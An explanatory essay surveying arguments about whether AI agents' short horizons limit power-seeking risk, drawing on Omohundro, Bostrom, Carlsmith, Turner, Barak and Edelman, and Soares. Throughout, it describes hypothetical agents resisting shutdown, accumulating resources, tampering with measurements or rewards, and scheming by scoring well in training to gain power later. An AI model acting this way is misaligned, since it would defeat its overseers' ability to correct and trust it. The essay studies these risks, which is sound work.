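# How long AI systems can act on their own, and what that means for the risk that they seek power

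## The argument about power-seeking and the three meanings of a long horizon

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in repeated steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. For almost two decades, some researchers have argued that sufficiently capable agents would tend to seek power, which means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from correction that nobody authorised them to have. They reason that power is useful for nearly any purpose, so an agent that is good at finding means to its ends would seek it even if the agent were not malicious and did not enjoy being in charge.

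One can accept most of this argument and still object that gathering power and using it both take time, while AI agents can act alone only for short stretches before they finish or go wrong. Whether this makes the danger small for now depends on which length one measures. People use the word "horizon" for at least three different lengths, and an agent can have a short horizon in one sense and a long one in another.

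### The argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system would show unless its designers took steps against them. His example was a chess robot, and in the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he asked how a machine that only plays chess could do any harm. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so the robot will rate being shut down as one of the worst outcomes and act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which all help it play more or better, and to improve its own software, because a better algorithm will help in every later game. This argument assumes that the robot has a great many games ahead of it, since a robot built to play only one game would gain much less from any of these actions.

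The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. The means he listed were survival, protecting one's present goals from alteration, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he drew a much darker conclusion. Gallow, a philosopher who examines the claim using decision theory, quotes him as calling existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

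In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith recast the power-seeking argument for the era of machine learning as a chain of six premises. He estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all six would hold by 2070, and raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

The three authors differ in a good many details. The core they share goes like this:

1. The agent has a goal, meaning that it selects its actions to bring about certain outcomes.
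2. It plans with a model of the world: it predicts what different actions would lead to and chooses among them on that basis.
3. The model is good enough to show that more resources, more access or simply staying switched on would serve the goal.
4. The agent is able to get these things.
5. So, unless something in its goals or its circumstances weighs against it, the agent will seek power.

The argument depends on the link between a faulty goal and power-seeking, which Carlsmith himself treats as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends all the electricity to one town, but never considers a plan that involves gaining more control. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue power,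 and from the far stronger claim that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it.

### Where length comes in

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation depends on assuming a goal that "extends some way into the future". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make the same point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), using computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive only until it hands over the cup.

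Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to seek power. Bostrom points out in a footnote that an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then go on gathering resources to keep checking that there really are 32, since each test makes it slightly more confident and nothing else competes for its effort. The agent has finished the task of making the paperclips, but its goal has no end date. To limit the motive for power, a goal needs a point in time after which nothing that happens makes a difference to the agent's choices.

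The length of the horizon also affects whether power is worth having, which is step 3 of the argument. Founding a company takes years to become worth the effort, whereas a password in an unprotected file is useful immediately. Carlsmith argues that a longer horizon leaves more time to gain power and use it, though he adds that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. The effort required matters too. Carlsmith observes that most people will never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

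Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which gaining power helped AI players quickly. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the blocks and lock them in place, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could reach them. Controlling these objects helped the hiders within the game, so they didn't need a long horizon to benefit from it. Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear how far these players planned anything in the sense of step 2.

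Step 4 concerns competence. An agent that loses track of what it is doing after an hour cannot carry out a scheme that takes a month, whatever its goal.

The short-horizon reply to the argument has two versions. Perhaps present agents have no reason to seek power, because their goals end too soon for power to be useful. Or perhaps they could not gain power if they tried, because they cannot carry out a long project. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

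### Three lengths

Suppose a company gives an agent a programming job that would take a skilled engineer forty hours, and the agent finishes it in two. Its goal is a working program, and nothing that might happen after delivery affects what it does.

The forty hours bear on the agent's *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. If the agent succeeds at about half of all jobs of this length, and does worse on longer ones, its 50 per cent time horizon is forty hours. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to those times, and read off the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. (Forty hours is beyond what they can currently establish.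 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning, added in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.)

The two hours are the agent's *running time*, which is how long it works by the clock without human input. Its *planning horizon* is how far into the future it is trying to affect outcomes. This is also at most two hours, because its goal covers nothing after delivery.

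People often confuse time horizon with running time. A METR note (2026) by one of the original study's main authors lists this misreading first. It explains that a time horizon is an amount of human labour that a model can replace with 50% reliability, and that models usually finish that labour much faster than people do. The example exaggerates the gap somewhat, since METR describes agents as typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up.

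An agent can also run for a long time on a task that is short by METR's measure. For example, an agent might watch a server for a month and restart it whenever it stops, without making any decision that would take a technician more than five minutes. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people. A task is long in METR's sense when the later steps make sense only in light of the earlier ones, as when an engineer debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a new fault.

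An agent might spend ten seconds on a single reply to a customer, wording it so that the customer will renew a contract next spring. The running time and the task are both short, but the planning horizon is most of a year.

That last case is a problem for anyone who is reassured by short horizons. We can measure running time with a clock and estimate the time horizon with a set of tests, but we have no comparable way to measure the planning horizon, which depends on what guides the agent's choices. Two agents could do the forty-hour job with identical keystrokes even if only one of them had aims that extended beyond the job.

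Proposals for regulation already use different meanings of a long horizon. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) traces the incentive to thwart human control to long-term planning, and proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan in this way. *Position* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. A rule like Osogami's might well cover the server watcher but not the ten-second reply, while the reverse might well be true of a rule aimed at long-term planners.

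### How a language model becomes an agent

The idea of AI systems that pursue goals is old. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) attribute the recent excitement about it to progress in language models. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It acts on the world only when other software carries out what it writes.

That software is the scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes a reply containing a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. The model can then use the contents of the file to write its next command. This continues until the model reports that the job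 is done or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text. METR tests models this way, with six independent runs at every task and a scaffold that its staff choose to suit the model.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record outgrows this window, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the older parts, or let the model keep notes in files. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works. So for an agent to keep an aim for weeks, the aim has to be stored either in the weights, as a tendency present at every step, or in text that the agent will read again.

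Carlsmith would not say that a model has a goal in the sense of step 1 if it writes a business plan because someone asked for one, since it does not write the plan to further an objective of its own. A model in a scaffold comes much closer, because it chooses actions in light of their results. But Carlsmith also allows for systems that plan towards an objective during a task and have no objective between tasks. A model running in the loop could be such a system, or it could have an objective that lasts between tasks.

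Training affects how far ahead a model's goals reach, and it works in episodes, which are roughly the stretches of activity over which training scores the model. Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode more strictly, as the period beyond which training does not actively penalise a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training scores a programming agent when it delivers a program, and nothing later affects the score, the episode ends at delivery. If the program breaks a month later, that does not lower the agent's score. Such training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens next month, but the model might care anyway. Carlsmith calls goals that extend past the end of the episode beyond-episode goals. A model with such goals could have a reason to score well now in order to have power later. He also thinks people move too fast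 from "the model wants reward on this episode" to "the model wants reward for all time".

### What the world adds to a long puzzle

A mathematician can spend forty hours on a proof that involves nothing but mathematics. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans many moves ahead, and Carlsmith counts it as a planner, but it models only the game. It has no representation of the people who could switch it off, so step 3 of the argument fails however long the game lasts.

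Running a shop for three months is different from solving a puzzle. The owner orders stock in March and finds out in May whether it was the right stock. Suppliers and customers have their own plans, and some of them lie. Prices change while the owner is still deciding. Many steps can't be undone, such as spending money or losing an employee, but in a puzzle one can usually go back to the last sound position and try again. METR's tasks are more like puzzles because they are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check for success. According to the METR author's note, none of them involves extended back-and-forth with a human, whereas most of the months-long work that people do requires collaboration.

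Most of what an agent would want power over, such as money, accounts and computing capacity, belongs to people who tend to notice when it goes missing. An agent that can do forty hours of self-contained programming has therefore not shown that it could take and keep any of these, though it also hasn't shown that it wouldn't try. Irreversible actions can count against the view that the risk is low, because a command that takes a second to run can delete a backup or send a credential to an outside machine, with effects that may last for years.

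### The views in dispute

The calm view is that current agents don't aim far enough ahead or stay coherent for long enough to benefit from seeking power, and that the risk will stay small until this changes. Its most direct opponents think that training a model to do long tasks well also gives it persistent goals, so this protection weakens as agents become more useful. Thorstad and other sceptics doubt that a long horizon would be enough to make an agent seek power, since it can plan years ahead without being inclined to take over anything. Some critics of the calm view think length is the wrong thing to watch, because an agent can seize access or evade correction during a task that lasts minutes. A more guarded position accepts this but holds that a lasting bid for power would require an agent to keep running, cover its costs and resist removal for months, and that the difficulty of doing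 so is the real protection.

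## The case that short horizons keep the risk small for now

Someone who thinks present AI agents pose little risk can accept that power is useful for almost any purpose. They need only show that these agents either lack the motive to seek power or can't keep working toward it long enough to get it, since either would be enough to prevent a lasting takeover.

### What the argument requires of an agent

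The premises of Carlsmith's argument concern only AI systems that meet three conditions:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

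Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could predict the effects of getting more computing power, or of resisting an attempt to switch it off, about as accurately as a person could. The system must also use this knowledge when it plans, so a language model doesn't qualify just because it can write a good essay about power.

The argument doesn't apply to a system that lacks even one of the three properties, though such a system may still do harm. Carlsmith compares this harm to a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up.

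None of the conditions is about how long a system can act on its own. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume long-term objectives, so a system that plans for an hour and then has no further aims still counts as an agentic planner. Length does matter somewhat for advanced capability, since a system that loses track of its task after a day is unlikely to beat the best humans at running a political campaign. It might still beat them at hacking, where a job can be much shorter, and Carlsmith warns that a system skilled only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely.

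So a system can meet all three conditions with a short horizon. The argument that the risk is small for now must depend on whether gaining power would help the agent within its planning horizon and whether the agent could finish the work needed to gain it. A simple calculation shows how these two factors interact.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step from its ordinary work. It could instead spend ten steps gaining power, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn three units per step for as long as its aims last. If its aims last N more steps, ordinary work earns N units and seeking power earns 3 × (N − 10), which is more only if N is greater than 15. With 12 steps left, seeking power would earn 6 units instead of 12, so even a ruthless agent would have no reason to do it.

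Suppose that each of the ten steps can fail, and that a single failure leaves the agent with nothing, perhaps because its operators notice and shut it down. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed about 60 per cent of the time, and the bid is worthwhile only if more than about 23 steps remain. At 90 per cent per step, the threshold rises to about 227. At 89 per cent, the bid is not worthwhile even if the future is endless, because a roughly 31 per cent chance of tripling the agent's income is worth less than keeping the income it has.

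| Reliability per step | Chance that all ten steps succeed | Steps that must remain if failure leaves nothing | Steps that must remain if failure costs only the ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | more than 15 | more than 15 |
| 95% | 60% | about 23 | about 18 |
| 90% | 35% | about 227 | about 24 |
| 89% | 31% | never pays | about 26 |

An agent might also have no fixed stopping point but care less about rewards the later they come. Researchers express this with a discount factor, which is the value, between 0 and 1, of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With an endless future, a reliability of p per step and a discount factor of d, the bid is worthwhile when 3 × (p × d)^10 is greater than 1, which requires p × d to be above roughly 0.896. Unreliability and impatience therefore have the same effect, and they multiply. An agent with 0.95 for both is just above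 that threshold, and lowering either to 0.94 takes it below. This supports the case that the risk is small for now, because an agent that is only slightly impatient and slightly unreliable may have no reason to seek power.

The result depends heavily on what an agent loses by failing, though. In the last column of the table, an agent that fails goes back to its ordinary work, and even at 89 per cent the bid is worthwhile once about 26 steps remain. In this illustration, unreliable agents lack a motive to make the bid only if somebody catches failed attempts and penalises them heavily.

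The length of the route to power matters even more. If power is one step away, as with a password in an unprotected file, an agent that succeeds only half the time does better by seeking it when more than three steps remain, even if failure leaves it with nothing. This is the arithmetic behind Carlsmith's remark about crossing the street for a billion-dollar cheque.

The agent also has to know how reliable it is. One that succeeds at 89 per cent of steps but believes it succeeds at 95 per cent may well attempt a takeover and will probably fail. Its incompetence makes a lasting takeover less likely, but people would still have to deal with whatever it did during the attempt.

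### A formal definition of power

The illustration assumes that power triples the agent's reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to show that power is useful without assuming any particular goal. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models of acting in an environment. Each has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

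Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They take many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent would do from that state under each, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount factor, R is a reward function, and V is the highest expected discounted reward that an agent with that reward function can get from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

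Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent is stuck in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in for good, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of the two rewards.

The theorems are about what is best for "most" reward functions. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for most of these versions if at least as many favour it as favour the alternative. Suppose that going right leads to a copy of every option available on the left, plus some extra ones. Then swapping the matching states turns any version that favours left into one that favours right, so at least as many versions favour right as favour left.

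This reasoning gives two results that hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. States with more options tend to have more POWER, and actions that keep more options open tend both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. But these results apply only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, and the paper describes the required symmetries as hard to satisfy. When the discount factor is exactly 0, the tendency can also shrink to a tie, because the agent considers only the reward of the next state. In the paper's example, the agent is then as likely to prefer the branch with few options as the branch with many.

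The results that apply to more realistic environments assume a discount factor of 1, which means that the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future and can ignore whatever happens before it finally settles. Turner and colleagues prove that such an agent tends to end up in larger sets of final states. It therefore tends to avoid shutdown, which is a single final state with no way out. In their Pac-Man example, if one keeps the rules but shuffles the rewards, it is usually best not to die straight away, even though most of the shuffled rewards look nothing like the real score.

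They prove less about discount factors just below 1. If an action leads to strictly more POWER than another at a discount factor of 1, it also does so at discount factors close enough to 1, because POWER changes continuously with the discount factor. They leave for future work a proof that such actions are also more likely to be optimal at those discount factors. They only conjecture that optimal agents with discount factors near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

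These theorems fit the view that short horizons keep the risk small better than the paper's title suggests, because the most widely applicable result about avoiding shutdown concerns an agent that values future rewards as much as immediate ones. But they don't prove that agents that discount the future are safe. Where the exact symmetry exists, an agent with any discount factor above 0 will tend to keep its options open. All of the results are about optimal policies in finite environments, while the policies that developers train are rarely optimal. Designers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them, as the paper notes, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the claim about catastrophe in any case.

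### Strategy in an unpredictable world

An optimal agent in one of these models knows the exact odds of each outcome of its actions. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue against alarm on the grounds that nobody has such knowledge of the real world. They still expect AI to surpass present human performance in software engineering, hacking and much else, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI system with long-term goals.

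Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI system with long-term goals would have a decisive advantage, because its opponents would be people who have powerful AI systems of their own, with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its merits when it is finished, as they can with the design for a bridge. Nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They argue that humans would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were far more powerful than all others in several key fields.

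They doubt this mainly because skill at processing information matters less the further ahead one looks. Complex weather models beat simple rules of thumb over days or weeks, but further out every forecast approaches the seasonal average. They think the same is true of business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. A company run by an AI chief executive might therefore do little better than one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers.

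Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw cognitive ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence about AI, because it compares people with other people, and the gap between a doctor and an executive is tiny compared with the gap Barak and Edelman expect between future AI systems and humans.

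A reader of the essay also objected to how it divides up occupations, because scientists have long-term programmes too. The reader's example was the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it without knowing whether the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned that outline into a proof.

Barak and Edelman make a separate argument about training. If a developer rewards a system only after a long sequence of actions, any of which can lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. If 95 per cent of steps avoid a dead end, a sequence of ten succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and a sequence of a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could avoid this problem because a player can go back to an earlier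 position in a game and try something else, which usually isn't possible in the real world.

Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that this gives a system no particular reason to develop long-term ones. For example, an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write a faulty test today, get a low score for it, and then easily get high scores from then on. They think it wouldn't, because its training maximised the score on each task separately rather than the total. They point out that GPT-3, an early large language model, already didn't make a similar trade-off. It learned to predict the next word, and it could have made all its later predictions easy by repeating "blah" forever, but it did not.

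Part of this argument is out of date. When the argument was made, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it widely to train agents.

The most substantial replies to Barak and Edelman's essay are in the comments on its LessWrong copy. One commenter agreed that focusing on narrow, short-term systems could delay the dangerous point significantly, though not indefinitely, but described two ways short-term training could still produce long-term goals.

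Ordinary business decisions could lengthen an AI's horizon. A company could score its AI programmer by reading the code, but it may get better results by running the code and seeing what users report in the first hour. The AI then learns to make the first hour look good, by interfering with the measurements if necessary. When the company discovers the damage a month later and trains against it, it is rewarding the AI for consequences a month away, and each such fix lengthens the horizon.

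A model might also happen to acquire a long-term goal during training and understand its situation. It would then do well on its short-term tasks so that training doesn't change the goal. Its scores would look the same as those of a model whose only goal is to do the tasks.

Edelman replied for himself and not for Barak. He found the hidden-goal story speculative but plausible, and he agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He also accepted that his and Barak's argument should lower some people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe but does not rule catastrophe out. That claim is much more modest than the one in the essay's title, and easier to defend.

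Elsewhere in the thread, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered to bet against anyone who thought that AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods. The person he was challenging did not hold that view, but expected such a system to work in pieces, each making progress that people could recognise, as a self-driving car might cross America by driving from one point to the next. A long autonomous run would therefore refute this version of the argument that the risk is small for now only if the system followed a strategy whose individual steps made no sense to the people watching.

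Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, partly supports Barak and Edelman. He argues that AI systems face limits that more computing power won't remove, because the number of possibilities a planner must consider grows rapidly with the size of the problem, and some uncertainties can't be resolved at all. In his view, these limits rule out perfect planning but not planning better than people do. An AI system competing with people only needs to plan better than they do, and although Pilditch saw no evidence of this in 2024, he thought it entirely feasible.

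Unpredictability can also be a reason to seek power. Someone who can't predict the next ten years has more reason to save money than someone who knows exactly what they will need, because money is useful in many futures. An agent that can't see far ahead might likewise gather resources. Barak and Edelman's argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI would carry out a clever long-term plot, but much less reason to doubt that it would steadily accumulate resources.

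### Keeping horizons short on purpose

Developers can try to keep their agents' aims short-term. Carlsmith thinks that such "myopic" objectives might well help. An agent that cares about next year may make sacrifices now to have more freedom later, for instance by behaving well until people deploy it. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no time to benefit from such sacrifices. It is also more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

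Customers want agents to do long jobs, which makes it difficult to keep the agents' horizons short. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a training method that tries to reconcile these aims. An overseer scores each step by how much it is likely to help in the long run, but training rewards the agent only for the score of its current step. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a later payoff, such as by tampering with its reward signal today to get high scores more easily tomorrow. Lindner concedes that the method does not prevent all bad behaviour, because the agent can still try to win approval by bad means within a single step. How much this matters presumably depends on how much the agent can do in one step.

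Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* addresses a similar problem. A model that cares only about performance people can check soon afterwards may be of little use for questions about the distant future. The proposal is to replace one long forecast with a chain of short ones. At each stage before the last, the model forecasts what it will predict at the next stage and is rewarded according to that later prediction. Only the last stage uses the real outcome.

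If methods like these work well, companies could use agents with short-term aims to do long-term work. Carlsmith doubts that this will be enough. People want to automate running factories and companies, managing scientific experiments and pursuing political goals. Agents with short-term aims could do parts of these jobs while humans handle the rest, but he expects competition to push towards automating the whole job.

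He also points out that developers often select systems for good performance without directly controlling what the systems aim at, so they might try to build a myopic agent and get something else. But he thinks myopia may be easier to instil and check for than most other properties because it is so coarse. Even if developers succeed, a period that is short enough to be safe today may be too long once agents can do more in it.

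In *Science*, Cohen and colleagues propose a legal ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They agree with those who think today's short horizons keep the risk small that the danger comes from long-term planning, but their conclusion is about future agents. If long-term planning gives agents the incentive to thwart human control, developers could safely keep building agents that lack it. The main problem is identifying such agents, because nobody has a reliable way to measure an agent's planning horizon.

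### Arguing from inability

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is called an inability argument, and it doesn't require knowing anything about the system's aims. The developer can use it as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

To make such an argument, the developer names a harm and identifies an ability that every route to it requires. Testers then try as hard as they can to get the model to show that ability. If it falls well short, the model can't cause the harm, whatever its goals. Long-horizon planning is a natural candidate, and Shevlane and co-authors listed it among the dangerous capabilities of AI models in 2023. Suppose taking and keeping control of a company's computers would require a month of connected work, and testers'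 best efforts can't get a model through more than a day of it. The model would then be safe in this respect, even if it aimed to take control.

A lack of ability can also weaken a system's motive to seek power. Carlsmith notes that less capable systems would find it harder to get, keep and use power, so they have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what people give them. The 89 per cent row of the table is an extreme case of this.

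An inability argument is weakest in its claim that the model can't gain power by any route. A test showing that a model can't manage a month-long project doesn't rule out a route that takes ten minutes. The planning also doesn't all have to happen inside one model. Carlsmith allows that many smaller systems could together amount to a planner even if none of them is one by itself, so testing each separately could miss an ability that they have only in combination.

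An argument that a model is safe because it can't do something also stops working once the model can do it. Carlsmith objects to relying on limited capabilities in general because developers have strong incentives to remove the limits. He suggests that they could use fairly advanced but still manageable systems to help find safety methods that work for stronger ones, though he warns that those systems might not have adequate plans either. A model's abilities can also change after testing. Carlsmith thinks such changes are easier to control if the model's weights stay fixed while it works, but he notes that people may also want systems that remember earlier events and learn on the job. If a developer tests a model without a long-term memory and later gives it one, the model's earlier failure at month-long work is no longer good evidence that it can't do such work.

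## The case that skill at long tasks brings persistent goals with it

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argued that an agent that can finish a month-long project but is still as obliging a tool as present agents is close to a contradiction. On his view, the limits that reassure some people about present agents are real, but whatever removes those limits will also remove the safety they provide.

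### Soares's argument

Some people who had noticed that language models don't seem to want anything asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. He said that their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

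He uses "want" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. In an example he borrows from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

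The argument is that long tasks in the real world run into unforeseen problems. A system that switched to a new target each time would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must notice each problem, work around it and return to the same target. Behaving this way amounts to wanting the target, in the behavioural sense of the word. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, and even counts a chess program as wanting checkmate to some extent.

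In an earlier comment quoted in the discussion, Soares argued that having an AI write out a complete plan for people to carry out would not avoid this for something like biological research. If each of twenty experiments could come out in ten ways, and each result called for a different next step, the plan would need 10^20 branches. It is far easier to keep the AI running and let it respond to results as they arrive.

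Soares also claims that a system need not pursue the target its developers trained it on, though he admits he offers even less argument for this second claim. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and then invented birth control. A developer might likewise end up with a system that is excellent at removing obstacles but has some other target, and people who try to switch it off would be another obstacle.

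A later review of the post illustrates the first claim with an investor who complains that AI can't yet found and run a company and a worried person who is relieved by this. Both are responding to the same fact. The reviewer finds the claim obvious but denies that it shows we are doomed. An AI could want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict, as it does in many people. The AI might also be built so that its wants never make betrayal attractive in a new situation. Or people could choose not to build AI systems that do long projects alone.

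### Wanting what one is told to want

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at finding the action that leads to the most X without wanting X. He proposed asking the same system which action would lead to the most Y. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out consequences, and the person asking chooses the target.

Christiano pointed out that language model agents already find ways around obstacles when asked to, so by Soares's definition they already want things. But arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't change with a different prompt or discover by testing. He thought Soares had shown that long tasks require the harmless kind of wanting and then drawn conclusions about the dangerous kind.

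He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. A system that earns high reward in many different situations may well come to want reward, or something that regularly accompanied it in training. But he thought this tendency grows with general competence, not specifically with task length. If he is right, short horizons are less reassuring than some people think, because a model that is very good at many short tasks could come to want such things before it could do a long task.

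Another commenter compared agents to companies. A company can follow a ten-year plan even though most of its employees only want to satisfy their managers this week. Someone replied that the employees do want something. The commenter agreed, but doubted that any of them needs long-term goals, and thought that how far ahead an agent's goals extend matters a great deal to how dangerous it is.

Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had offered a bet to Barak and Edelman's readers, defended Soares. He agreed that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want something. Soares, he added, had not claimed that an AI's wants must be hidden or uncontrollable. He thought whether people can see and control what capable agents want was a separate question for later. Christiano answered that in that case one could just show people language model agents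 achieving goals and warn that the agents will get better at it. Kokotajlo said he already gave almost exactly that pitch.

So part of the disagreement was about a word, and the rest was about how long people will be able to choose an agent's target. A commenter who sided with Christiano argued that the agents of 2023 were safe because people had engineered the prompts and scaffolds that kept them on course, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. He conceded that this would no longer hold if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and agents got most of their power from it.

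One sceptic asked for falsifiable predictions and made his own. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that readers, in a blind comparison, would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If AI could do this, he was 85 per cent confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could, which makes the chance of both about 60 per cent. He expected agency to come mostly from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise and try again, rather than from the model itself.

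### Goals that outlast the task

Soares's definition does not specify when the wanting stops. An agent could return to its target after every setback for a month and then have no further aims once it delivers the work. *Artificial Id* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent that runs for days on one objective and then ends, and one that carries its drives from one task into the next, where they influence what it does.

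Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* addresses the same gap. It distinguishes goals that end with the training episode from goals that extend beyond it, and describes two ways training could produce the second kind.

A beyond-episode goal might arise before the model understands that it is in training, because the goal leads to good work. For example, a programming agent whose goal is for the company's software to run well for years may write much the same code as one whose goal is only to pass today's tests. If their scores are equal, training does not favour the agent with the shorter-term goal. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely if developers try to make models optimise over long periods.

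They could do so by making the episodes long. In a year-long episode, even a model whose goal ends with the episode has a year in which power would be useful. Carlsmith notes that a model that cares only about its reward within the episode could still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape, especially if the episode is quite long. Developers could also use short episodes to train a model to pursue distant outcomes, for instance by scoring today's business plan on its likely effects in ten years. The method Lindner described works roughly like this, and its safety depends on the model learning to care about the score rather than the effects in ten years.

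The other way starts once the model understands its situation. Scoring well now can help it gain power later, so many different goals would produce good scores, while the harmless goals that produce them are much more specific. Carlsmith worries that training might turn a model into a schemer, which scores well as a way to gain power, because this is the easiest way to raise its score. He estimates about a 25 per cent chance that a coherent, self-aware and somewhat better-than-human model would perform well partly as a strategy for gaining power if developers trained it by ordinary methods on varied long tasks. He thinks training on shorter tasks could lower the risk.

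He also has serious doubts. Until a model understands that it is in training, any goal that leads it to give up reward now for something later will lower its score, so training will select against that goal. Training changes a model in small steps, and perhaps no series of small improvements leads from an honest model to a scheming one. A schemer must also put effort into working out when to behave and when to defect, which may hurt its performance. Scoring well may also fail to protect its goals, because training keeps changing the model.

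### Whether agents keep to a goal

The research most relevant to Soares's first claim tests whether agents keep a goal under pressure to abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with each step covering one quarter. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers then sent the agents news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly ordered them to change the goal.

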